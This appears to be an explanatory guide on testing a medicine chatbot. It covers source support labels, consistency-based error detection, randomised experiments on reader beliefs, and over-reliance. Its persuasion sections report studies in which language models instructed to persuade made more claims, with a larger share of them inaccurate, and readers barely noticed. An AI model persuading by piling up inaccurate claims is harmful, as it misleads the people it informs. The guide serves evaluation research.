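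One proposal is to label how a source supports a statement, for example by quotation, paraphrase or inference, with or without extra assumptions. Suppose the Telvadin leaflet reads "Adults: no more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours". "Adults shouldn't take more than four a day" is a paraphrase. "The limit is 2 grams" is an inference that needs only arithmetic. "Your 85-year-old mother can take four" is an inference that assumes the limit applies to adults of every age and state of health, and a pharmacist should check it first.

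A chatbot can draw a wrong conclusion from correct figures, as Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found in 2026. For its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, researchers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. One question was how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* ("Five AI chatbots put through an accuracy test"), Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. Both figures and the subtraction were right, but the result, 12,210, still included the arrivals on 1 August. A grader who only checked that the two figures were in the source would have missed the error.

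More labels give graders more ways to disagree. Sarkar and colleagues plan to measure agreement but have not yet reported any figures. They warn that graders may struggle to apply a long list consistently, because almost any inference can be said to rest on some unstated assumption.

An invented example illustrates the possible drawback. Two pharmacists each label 100 sentences, and each calls 80 supported and 20 unsupported. They agree on 92, and chance agreement would be 68%, so kappa is 0.75. They then divide the supported sentences into kinds.

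| Invented example: 100 sentences | Number given this label by each pharmacist | Number on which they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 20 | 18 |
| Paraphrase | 40 | 30 |
| Inference | 20 | 10 |
| Unsupported | 20 | 16 |

They now agree on 74 sentences, chance agreement is 28%, and kappa falls to 0.64. Agreement is lowest on inferences, which most need a second look. The tester can still merge the three kinds of support to recover the original kappa of 0.75, so the finer labels take more time but don't make the simple supported rate less reliable.

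To save the pharmacists time, a program can find the exact quotations, leaving them to judge only whether each remaining supported sentence needs a step that the source doesn't state. When they disagree, they can treat the sentence as an inference and write down the missing step. For the 85-year-old, that step is "the adult limit applies at any age", which they can check against the guideline.

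## Whether agreement shows that an answer is right

Checking facts and sources takes reference answers, documents and a pharmacist's time. Repeating a question takes none of these, so testers would save a lot of work if agreement between a model's answers showed that the answers were right. Several methods rely on this idea, and they detect some kinds of error well but miss others completely.

### Why invented answers tend to vary

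Suppose a user asks for someone's birthday. If the date appeared often in the training text, the model gives it a high probability and repeated runs agree. If the model has no information and picks evenly among 365 dates, two runs agree only 1 time in 365, so agreement is good evidence that the model wasn't guessing.

Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right when there are few possible answers. A model that answers "Yes" with probability 0.9 to any question it can't answer will return "Yes" all ten times it is asked the same question about 35% of the time.

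Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used agreement to detect invented statements without an outside source. They had GPT-3 write 238 short encyclopedia articles about people, then write each one 20 more times at a temperature of 1. In one form of the test, a language model checks whether each new version supports a given sentence from the original. If 18 of the 20 versions don't, the sentence scores 0.9 and is probably invented. People labelled the 1,908 original sentences and found 27% fully accurate. The test identified the false sentences better than GPT-3's token probabilities did.

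A new version may fail to support a true sentence because it covers something else, such as the person's family instead of their career. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem when they applied semantic entropy to long answers. They split 21 biographies into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer each question three more times.

On shorter answers, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

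Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only arbitrary errors, which they called confabulations. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They excluded systematic reasoning errors and mistakes learned from training data, and warned that their method doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Putting a neutral sentence first

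A model may repeat an answer only because the prompt is identical each time. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) therefore put a sentence before the question that was on the same topic but had no bearing on the answer. One prompt began with a remark that artists can release an EP (a short record) at any point in their careers, followed by the question of which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The researchers collected 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with added sentences, then measured how far the two sets differed. A small difference gives a high score, which they call cross-contextual consistency, or C3.

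They tested 16 models on six benchmarks and compared C3 with three other signals.

| Average AUROC (Wu and colleagues) | C3 | Plain repetition | Paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Biographies | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
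| Common sense (multiple choice) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| School statistics (multiple choice) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 did best on every benchmark, though its lead over plain repetition was often small, and it takes 60 answers per question. Asking the models how confident they were was almost useless. The two multiple-choice tests had the lowest scores, as one would expect if agreement means less when there are few possible answers. On school statistics, Wu and colleagues also found a cluster of questions that models kept answering wrongly whatever sentence came first.

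C3 can be close to perfect even when a model's answers disagree with each other. If a model answers "four tablets" half the time and "six" half the time, both with and without the extra sentence, the two sets of answers hardly differ. The tester should therefore report plain agreement as well.

### Choosing a cut-off

A tester who uses such a score has to decide how much agreement is enough to accept an answer. The AUROC doesn't show where to set this cut-off, because it summarises performance across all cut-offs and doesn't depend on how often the model is right.

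Suppose version B of the invented assistant answers 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones. The tester asks each question ten more times and counts how many of the new answers match the one the user would see. The AUROC is 0.82 in both sets, about the same as for C3 on short factual questions.

| Invented example: matching answers out of 10 | Easy questions: right / wrong | Share right at this level or above | Hard questions: right / wrong | Share right at this level or above |
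|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 480 / 26 | 95% | 120 / 104 | 54% |
| 8 or 9 | 200 / 34 | 92% | 50 / 136 | 41% |
| 5 to 7 | 80 / 60 | 86% | 20 / 240 | 28% |
| Fewer than 5 | 40 / 80 | 80% | 10 / 320 | 20% |

If the assistant answers only when at least eight of the ten match, it is right on 92% of the easy questions it answers but only 41% of the hard ones. Even at the strictest cut-off, it gives 26 wrong answers to the easy questions and 104 to the hard ones, and it withholds 320 right answers to the easy questions.

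The best cut-off depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose the makers use the 75% confidence threshold, under which a wrong answer loses three points. On the easy questions, answers with eight or nine matches are right 85% of the time (200/234), and those with five to seven are right 57% of the time. The cut-off for easy questions should therefore be eight matches. On the hard questions, the assistant should abstain even when all ten match.

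Real results show the same effect. Wu and colleagues also calculated C3's average precision, which is roughly the share of accepted answers that are right, averaged over the cut-offs. On the short factual questions, most of which the models got wrong, it was only 0.389.

At an AUROC of 0.597, as on school statistics, no cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones well. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that keeps 80% of the right answers also keeps about 69% of the wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.823, it would keep about 32% of the wrong ones.

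### Errors that a model repeats every time

Version A gave the Telvadin limit as six tablets in all 20 runs, so a test based on repetition would rate this dangerous mistake as highly reliable. A model can learn such an error from a misprint that many websites have copied, or from a leaflet that was correct when the model was trained but is now outdated.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as repeated if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They tested four small models on two sets of questions. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones. This result is almost true by definition, because errors chosen for their lack of variation will have very low entropy.

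Tan and colleagues also tested asking the model to judge whether its own answer was true, a method that doesn't depend on answers varying. It too did worse on repeated errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 for varying ones. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more.

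Comparing repeated answers may therefore reveal a smaller share of errors as models improve. If a model makes 100 errors that vary between samples and 40 that repeat, and a new version makes only 50 that vary but still 40 that repeat, the repeated share rises from 29% to 44%. A unanimous answer from the new version may still be more likely to be right, because the new version also gives more right answers. Tan and colleagues would probably have counted fewer errors as repeated if they had sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.5, because answers vary more at higher temperatures.

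### Errors that follow from an earlier one

Each sentence a model writes in a long answer depends on the sentences before it. If version A invents a launch date for Telvadin, it may then invent a history that fits the date, and it may be more consistent about the history than about the date.

In the single-author preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that came straight after another unsupported claim than on the first unsupported claim in a run. There were 10,900 of these follow-on claims and 2,858 first ones. In the largest model, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the smallest, the ratio was 1.08.

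The labels came from Claude with web search, and nobody checked a sample by hand. Chakrabarti explains the pattern by comparing each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model, which he treats as an oracle, but a stronger model can be wrong. The entropy comparison also covers only unsupported claims. If entropy falls as much on supported claims later in an answer, a detector could correct for the drop, so we can't tell from these figures how many more errors the detector would miss.

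A tester can reduce the problem by asking about each claim in a new conversation, as long as the question doesn't contain the earlier error. For example, if an earlier answer included a false launch date of 2015 for Telvadin, the tester can ask "Which company owns Telvadin?" instead of "Which company bought Telvadin after its launch in 2015?", which repeats the false date.

### Models that check their own answers

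Some developers have a model review its own output before anyone sees it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests whether ten models apply a concept the same way when they write and when they review. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers its own question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.40 on this test. They averaged 0.89 when they had to give a valid example of a concept and then judge the example.

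The researchers then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a collection that doctors had confirmed. Models whose own answers were more consistent also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. A 0.1 rise in agreement was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

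This is weak evidence of a general rule because it comes from only ten models. If there were no link, a result this strong would occur about 4% of the time. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The link also became much weaker when the researchers removed one of their 12 tests. In that test, a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then judges it. A model that approves whatever it reads would do well on many of these tests and also approve its own mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig, whose work OpenAI partly funded, acknowledge that they did not fully separate this tendency from real consistency.

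Still, the result is a reason not to choose between A and B based on which is more self-consistent. In the forecasting studies, by contrast, more consistent models were usually more accurate, so whether consistency goes with higher or lower accuracy seems to depend on the task.

### Agreement between different models

If one model repeats its own mistakes, a tester might put the same question to a second model from another company. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones.

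Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

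*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. In the most extreme case, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. On six other questions, 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer.

Suppose version B and a second model are each right on 80% of questions, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| Invented example: 1,000 questions | Errors fall on unrelated questions | Errors tend to fall on the same questions |
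|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 24 | 72 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 16 | 48 |
| Only one right | 320 | 160 |
| Share right when the two agree | 96% | 91% |

When the second model agrees with version B, the chance that B is right rises from 80% to 91%. This is useful, but the chance would rise to 96% if their errors were unrelated. When the two disagree, B is right only 38% of the time (80 of 208).

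The choice of second model can greatly affect how often it gives the same wrong answer as the first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared repeated answers from four pairs of models on hard science questions. Among comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, the share where both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47%.

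Tan and colleagues found a more encouraging result on questions without answer choices. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the larger Llama model presumably got many of Qwen's questions right. A second model from a different family is therefore worth trying, especially a more accurate one, but the tester has to measure how often the two models share errors.

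### When to rely on agreement

Agreement is usable evidence that an answer is right when the tester has measured how often agreeing answers are right. To do this, the tester takes a sample of questions with reference answers and counts how many answers are right at each level of agreement. The results should be applied only to the same version of the assistant and the same kind of question. The method works best for open questions with many possible answers but only one right one.

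The sample should include plenty of unanimous answers, because the tester will accept those without checking. If pharmacists check 100 randomly chosen unanimous answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. That rate may be acceptable for launch dates but not for dose limits.

Only disagreement is informative if there is no such sample, if a common mistake is likely, or if developers have adjusted the model to make its answers agree. Contradictory answers still reveal errors if the question has only one right answer. Version A's 20 answers about taking Telvadin with food split 11 to 9, so the tester knows without opening the leaflet that at least nine are wrong. Its 20 identical answers about the six-tablet limit could all be right or all be wrong, and a pharmacist has to look up the limit to find out.

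## Measuring what readers come to believe

Measuring how an answer changes readers' beliefs requires an experiment with a comparison group. Asking readers only after they have read the answer doesn't show how many of them it misled. When 71 of 100 readers thought that Telvadin was safe for people with a stomach ulcer, some may have thought so already, and others may have guessed.

### Assigning readers at random

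A computer randomly assigns each reader to get version A's answer, version B's answer or a control text on another subject. With enough readers, the three groups will be alike on average in age, health and everything else that affects beliefs, including things nobody measured. If readers chose a version themselves, cautious people might prefer B, and their caution would look like an effect of B's answers.

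Suppose readers rate from 0 to 100, before and after reading, how likely it is that an adult can safely take six Telvadin tablets in 24 hours.

| Invented example: average belief that six tablets are safe | Before | After | Change | Effect compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A ("up to six") | 42 | 70 | +28 | +24 |
| Version B ("at most four") | 42 | 18 | −24 | −28 |
| Control text about bicycles | 42 | 46 | +4 | |

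The control group's belief rose by 4 points although its text didn't mention Telvadin, perhaps because the first question made six tablets seem like a normal number. Without a control group, the tester would have attributed 28 points to version A instead of 24.

The interpretation of the effect depends on the control text. If the control group reads an unrelated text of similar length, both groups spend the same time reading, so the comparison isolates the answer's content. If the control group reads the official leaflet, the experiment shows whether the assistant informs patients better or worse than the leaflet. Comparing only A with B would show which is better, but not whether either is better than no answer.

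### Wording the question

The question should be about the belief that could harm someone. Readers who are mistaken about ulcers could still correctly answer "Does Telvadin contain ibuprofen?", so evaluators should ask "Can someone with a stomach ulcer take Telvadin?" instead.

Asking readers a question before they read the text shows them what to look for. The tester can hide the question among others about different medicines, or skip it for a random half of the readers and check whether the effect is the same for them. Averaging answers to several questions about the same belief partly cancels out random slips.

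The tester should also ask readers what the text said. Someone who still thinks six tablets are safe after reading "at most four" may have misread the answer, or may have understood it but not believed it, and clearer wording would help only with misreading.

### How many readers

Suppose the makers want to detect an effect of 5 points, and readers' ratings have a standard deviation of 25. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points (the experiment's power). Each group then needs about

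2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² = 392

readers. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Three groups need about 1,176 readers. To detect half the effect, 2.5 points, each group needs four times as many.

Adjusting for readers' ratings before reading can greatly reduce the number of readers needed. If the ratings before and after reading have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36, so about 141 readers per group are enough.

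The readers in each group should also see many different outputs, since a single one may not be typical of its version.

### Follow-ups, drop-outs and guesses about the purpose

A belief reported a minute after reading may not last, so the tester should ask again some weeks later. This takes a larger experiment, because effects fade and some readers don't return. If an effect shrinks from 5 points to 2, detecting it without the first rating takes 2,450 readers per group. If only 70% return, the tester has to recruit 3,500 per group.

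Drop-outs can bias an experiment's result if they are more common in one group. For example, a long answer may drive away impatient readers, and those who stay may be easier to convince. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assigning them to groups, and there was some evidence that the losses differed between groups. They recalculated their results as if everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main findings held. If 5% of a group leave and the others move by 10 points, this method lowers the effect from 10 points to 9.5.

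Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Hiding the study's purpose reduces this, and so does measuring a decision that costs participants money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let participants give part of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. A late follow-up also helps, because by then participants are less likely to remember what the researcher seemed to want.

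### Switching sides and shifting in strength

Beliefs can change without crossing the middle of the scale. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, therefore used two measures. A belief switch is a change from one side of the midpoint to the other. A belief shift is the distance that someone moves toward the AI's position:

shift = a × (rating after − rating before)

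where a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it.

| Invented example: version B opposes the claim that six tablets are safe | Before | After | Switch? | Shift | Wu and colleagues' category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 52 | 48 | Yes | 4 | Flip |
| Reader 2 | 95 | 65 | No | 30 | Weakening |
| Reader 3 | 30 | 10 | No | 20 | Reinforcement |
| Reader 4 | 40 | 60 | Yes | −20 | Deviation |

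A tester who counted only switches would give Reader 1's tiny change more weight than Reader 2's large one. Wu and colleagues made such small switches more likely by not allowing a rating of exactly 50, which forced people with no opinion to take a side.

The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting data. The 304 American participants each rated 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions, before and after reading an AI's comment. The comments varied in detail and tone. Detailed comments contained at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, while brief ones contained one source and one fact. The tone was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("Undoubtedly").

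Readers' beliefs moved toward the AI's by an average of 10.6 points after hesitant comments, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Adding detail to hesitant comments, the baseline in the statistical model, increased the shift by about 3.7 points. Detail and a neutral tone also made readers more likely to switch, while an emphatic tone had no clear effect.

Wu and colleagues suggest that too much confidence makes an AI less persuasive. But they compared the neutral and emphatic tones only with the hesitant one, not with each other, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. Every participant read an AI comment, so the experiment can compare kinds of comment, but the 10.6 points don't measure the effect of a hesitant comment compared with no comment.

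In 19.3% of cases, participants moved away from the AI's position. Many had misunderstood it, which is a good reason to ask readers what a text said. When participants misidentified which side the AI was on, they moved away from its real position 75% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise.

The researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. The AI was always right about these claims, so if the researchers applied this rule to the ratings given after the comments, they removed some of the people who had followed the AI least. Ten people can't have changed the results much, but a tester should base exclusions on what participants do before they read the text.

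### Political persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest of these studies in 2025, first as a preprint and then in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with language models, most of which had instructions to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

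Persuasive conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with the control group. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5, so an experiment in which people read only one answer may underestimate a chatbot's effect. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Telling the model to give many facts and pieces of evidence worked best of the eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

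The researchers then had a version of GPT-4o with web search check 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. However, most changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

| Results from Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
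|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models, choosing each reply from at least 12 by predicted persuasion | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models, training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

Instructing models to give facts also made their claims less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, which moved opinions by 15.9 points, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged about 6 claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate.

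False claims may be a side effect of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. Llama 3.1 405B was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the analysis of all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict extra persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

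These results are a reason not to choose a version of the medicine assistant based on how convincing readers find it. Training version B to convince readers might produce more claims per answer and more errors among those claims.

### AI against expert persuaders

The 2026 preprint compares AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policies in writing with a human or an AI, without knowing which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so they also spent time in conversation.

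| Results from Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Among people who at first opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. The human debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. During coaching they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

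The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The researchers think the number of claims explains most of the AI's advantage. But participants felt less understood by the slower AI and enjoyed the conversation less, which may also have made it less persuasive.

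In the charity experiment, people who had talked with AI gave 21 pence more of their £1 bonus than the control group, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. This is evidence that AI can affect actions as well as ratings, though giving away part of such a small bonus is an easy decision.

The effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again. For opinions, this was five to ten months after the conversations. Among the roughly 69% of original participants who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

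Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is unlikely to come from participants saying what researchers wanted to hear. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 points was politeness and how much was persuasion that wore off. Unlike the main experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered.

### Credibility and impressions of the writer

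A text can affect readers without changing their opinion on an issue. It may seem more or less credible, for example, or change what they think of the person who wrote it.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through a chain of 100 steps. At each step, Gemini 3.0 Flash was given the previous text and told to share the important parts with the next AI. People then read either the original text or the final version. They rated the final versions as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered their facts less well and saw less balance between viewpoints in them.

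Recall was probably poorer partly because the facts were no longer in the text. On average, only about 9 of the 26 details in a short news article about library repairs were left at the end of the chain. Names and places tended to remain, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared. Texts that began with different degrees of certainty also ended up moderately confident, close to the tone that changed readers' beliefs most in the experiment on detail and confidence.

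Few texts go through 100 steps, but most of the loss occurred in the first 20. If one model summarises the Telvadin leaflet and another rewrites the summary, the final version could lose the warning about ulcers and still seem more trustworthy than the leaflet. The tester should therefore measure credibility and recall separately, and check whether the text still contained the facts that readers did not remember.

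Readers also form an impression of the writer. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines this impression. In its main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote a version from each writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 scales without being told about AI. The study compared the AI versions with the same writers' own paragraphs, so differences between writers can't explain the results.

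When writers used AI, readers rated them as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5), and rated their paragraphs as much more informative (by 23.4). The odds that a reader would place the writer in a higher education category were 5.3 times as high. These impressions matched what writers had reported about themselves less closely than impressions from the unaided paragraphs did. Yet writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

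Two further experiments measured the effects on trust and persuasion. In a game with real money, readers entrusted an average of 1.6 pence more, out of 20, to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs than to those who wrote without AI. The AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further. Both differences were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and the difference in persuasion disappeared where those impressions had changed little.

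Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distorted impressions are responsible. But AI changed impressions most when the original paragraph was weak, so those readers may have responded to a better argument rather than to a false picture of the writer. If pharmacists use the medicine assistant to write to patients, a tester could ask patients how sure the pharmacist seemed, then ask the pharmacist how sure they were.

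### Paid participants and ordinary readers

All the experiments on opinions and impressions described here, apart from the chain of 100 steps, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the participants may not be typical of the wider public. In the study by Wu and colleagues, about 85% had a university degree, a far higher share than among American adults, and 94% had at least moderate trust in AI.

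The tester can recruit a sample that matches the population in age, sex and education, but people who sign up for paid studies may still differ from that population in patience or curiosity. In the 2026 experiments on persuasion, AI had a clear advantage in 45 of 49 subgroups. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one kind of person, though all the participants had volunteered for such studies.

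Attention is probably a bigger difference. The conversations in those experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic payment and continued for seven on average, so many seem to have been interested. Outside a study, most people would never start such a conversation. If it moves opinions by 10 points but only 1 person in 20 would have one, the average effect on the public is half a point.

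Unlike paid participants, people who use a medicine assistant want the answer to a question they asked. They may read more carefully, and someone with the tablets in front of them can check the box. They may also be old, ill or in pain. The assistant's makers could run the full experiment online, then repeat the most important comparison with a few hundred patients recruited through pharmacies. If the effect is similar, they have better grounds for relying on the online results.

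### Whether a change of belief is an improvement

A large effect on readers' beliefs is good only if it moves them toward the truth. In the experiment on detail and confidence, participants' accuracy on factual claims rose from 63% to 80% after they read the AI's comments, because the AI was always right. If it had been wrong, the same willingness to follow it would have lowered their accuracy.

Readers may not notice when claims are inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

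The tester should combine each shift in readers' beliefs with the result of the fact-check. Suppose version A moves readers 20 points toward whatever it says and is right 60% of the time, while version B moves them 12 points but is right 90% of the time.

| Invented example | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the answer | 20 | 12 |
| Share of answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
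| Average shift toward the truth | 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 | 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 12 = 9.6 |

Version A is more persuasive, but version B leaves readers better informed. The calculation assumes that readers are equally likely to follow right and wrong answers, and the tester has to measure whether they are. The tester also has to count beliefs about dangerous doses separately.

Political opinions often have no reference answer. Whether a country should build more flats in a quiet suburb depends partly on what people value, so a tester can't score a 10-point shift in either direction as an error or a correction. The tester can still check the factual claims that produced the shift and test whether readers now believe any false ones.

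## Measuring whether readers trust the right answers

An assistant that is sometimes wrong does the least harm if readers follow its right answers and reject its wrong ones. To find out whether they do, the tester gives readers a known mix of right and wrong answers and counts how often they follow each kind.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The tester has to measure both, because a reader can avoid either error entirely by always rejecting or always accepting the advice.

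Suppose the hypothetical medicine assistant answers 85% of questions correctly, and readers adopt 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. When they don't adopt an answer, they decide for themselves and are right half the time, sometimes because they reach the assistant's answer on their own.

| Invented example: 2,000 questions | Readers adopt 60% of wrong answers | Readers adopt 30% of wrong answers |
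|---|---|---|
| Right answers that readers adopt | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| Assistant right, reader decides alone and is right | 85 | 85 |
| Assistant wrong, reader decides alone and is right | 60 | 105 |
| Readers' final accuracy | 83.75% | 86% |

In the first case, readers would have done better to copy the assistant every time. By doubting it, they corrected 60 of its errors but got 85 questions wrong that it had answered correctly. They would have done better than the assistant only if they had adopted fewer than about 43% of its wrong answers.

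If the assistant were right 95% of the time, readers who doubted a tenth of its right answers couldn't be more accurate than it, even by rejecting every wrong one. Under-reliance therefore does more harm as an assistant improves. As with the other scores, the tester should count dangerous answers separately.

### Recording what readers do

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action that a tester can observe. In the study, researchers planted errors in a model's replies and checked how far they influenced participants' final answers.

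As in an experiment on beliefs, the tester should also ask readers for their own answer before showing them the model's. Suppose 100 readers see the wrong Telvadin limit of six tablets and 60 then answer "six". If 25 of those 60 already believed it, only 35 of the other 75 readers switched, or 47%.

If 15% of the test answers are wrong, a reader who sees 20 answers sees only three errors, so the tester needs many readers to measure over-reliance precisely. A higher share of wrong answers gives more data on over-reliance from each reader but may make readers more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. Before readers leave, the tester must correct every wrong answer they saw about a medicine.

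### Source passages and generated explanations

Many assistants show supporting information so that readers can check an answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information in a study of 162 Americans. Participants judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

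| Results from Irons and colleagues | Full article | Three passages | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

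The two calculated rows assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with passages. The explanation group also accepted more of the right answers, which offset most of the harm to overall accuracy.

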